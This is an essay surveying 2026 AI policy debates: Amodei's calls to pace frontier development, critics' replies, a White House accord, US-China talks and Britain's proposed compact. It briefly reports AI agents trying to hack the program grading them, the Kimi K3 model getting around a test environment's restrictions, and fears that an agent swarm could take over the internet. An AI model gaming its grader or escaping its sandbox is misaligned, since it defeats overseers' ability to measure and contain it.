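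Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He cited the growing use of AI to build AI and the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment research.

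He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

On the day the essay came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks after its agents behaved in unintended ways. These are signs that competitors will sometimes give up a little speed for safety. Agreeing on a shared speed limit is harder, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei wanted governments to grant an exemption, while Altman thought companies could start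 on shared standards without one.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make AI safer. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up everyone else.

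In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think improving them justifies the race. The quick agreement on evaluators supports Amodei's claim that companies copy one another. But letting evaluators in hurts a company much less than losing its lead does, so the agreement is weak evidence that companies would copy a long delay. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its competitors' response will be a better test.

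Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved its lead would benefit the company. This is a good reason for somebody other than the leading company to decide how fast AI development should go, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger, since a policy can benefit Anthropic and also make AI safer.

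On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it commits companies to monitoring their models, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, hiring an outside evaluator and giving a board committee responsibility for the whole system. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. A company that wanted to move faster could look for a less demanding evaluator.

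Companies can also influence the race between countries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used the threat of China to seek military contracts and lighter regulation since 2018. That year, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, warned that a race for AI dominance endangers all states. Some of these executives may sincerely fear China. But a company that persuades a government to race can weaken the rules that would have made its own AI safer, and that AI may not care about the company or its country.

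### What governments said and did in 2026

Governments showed in 2026 that they could recognise the danger of losing control of AI and still put winning the race first. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China's official AI safety frameworks have, since 2024, included a loss-of-control scenario in which an AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. Yet in September 2026 a senior Chinese official described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

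Engineers at some leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that they were at least months behind the Americans, so the danger seemed remote. In the model, this amounts to believing that *p* is close to 1 for the systems they expect to build soon. The belief is risky even for current systems. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment, much as American models had.

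In November, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a stronger warning. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) summarises the article as saying that an AI undergoing an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language about such a risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may see it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

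Each country also has reasons to doubt that the other's concern about safety is sincere. Xi Jinping has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, but when he said so in July he also criticized countries that put their own security above that of others, which Mint read as a reference to American limits on chip exports. A country that is behind would benefit from slowing the leader down even if it had no fear of AI. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for this, since Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating on safety.

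When Xi visited Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. An AI's indifference should encourage this kind of cooperation, because if a misaligned AI would be equally bad for both countries, each gains from helping the other avoid building one.

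Suppose that each country's AI has a 60% chance of being aligned, and that one country gives the other a safety method that raises the other's chance to 70%. With *v* at 0.5 and an even race, sharing the method raises the first country's expected value from 0.45 to 0.475. The gain disappears if the method also speeds up the rival enough to cut the first country's chance of winning to 40%. Governments therefore have good reason to share warnings and safety tests but to be more careful with methods that also make AI more capable.

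Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described their approaches as contrasting and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions and not letting AI take major military action by itself. Such a rule might reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a misaligned AI.

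The next day, Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that no details or date for negotiations were available. Trump had claimed in September that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, so the way he talked about the risk had really changed, though his policy changed less. At the same press conference, he promised to keep promoting American data centres and to sell China only older chips.

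Britain, by contrast, has little chance of building the first superintelligence. It can gain only if *p* rises or the winner treats it well, and it has no lead to lose by calling for caution. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good.

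Burnham based his warning on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute found that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain spends about eight times as much on the institute as the United States spends on its equivalent, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the compact would need the support of the racing countries, which have more to lose from it than Britain does.

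Timing is another difficulty. Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, though he accepts the world can't wait until then to act. If Amodei's estimate is right, a swarm of AI agents capable of taking over the internet could exist before the summit.
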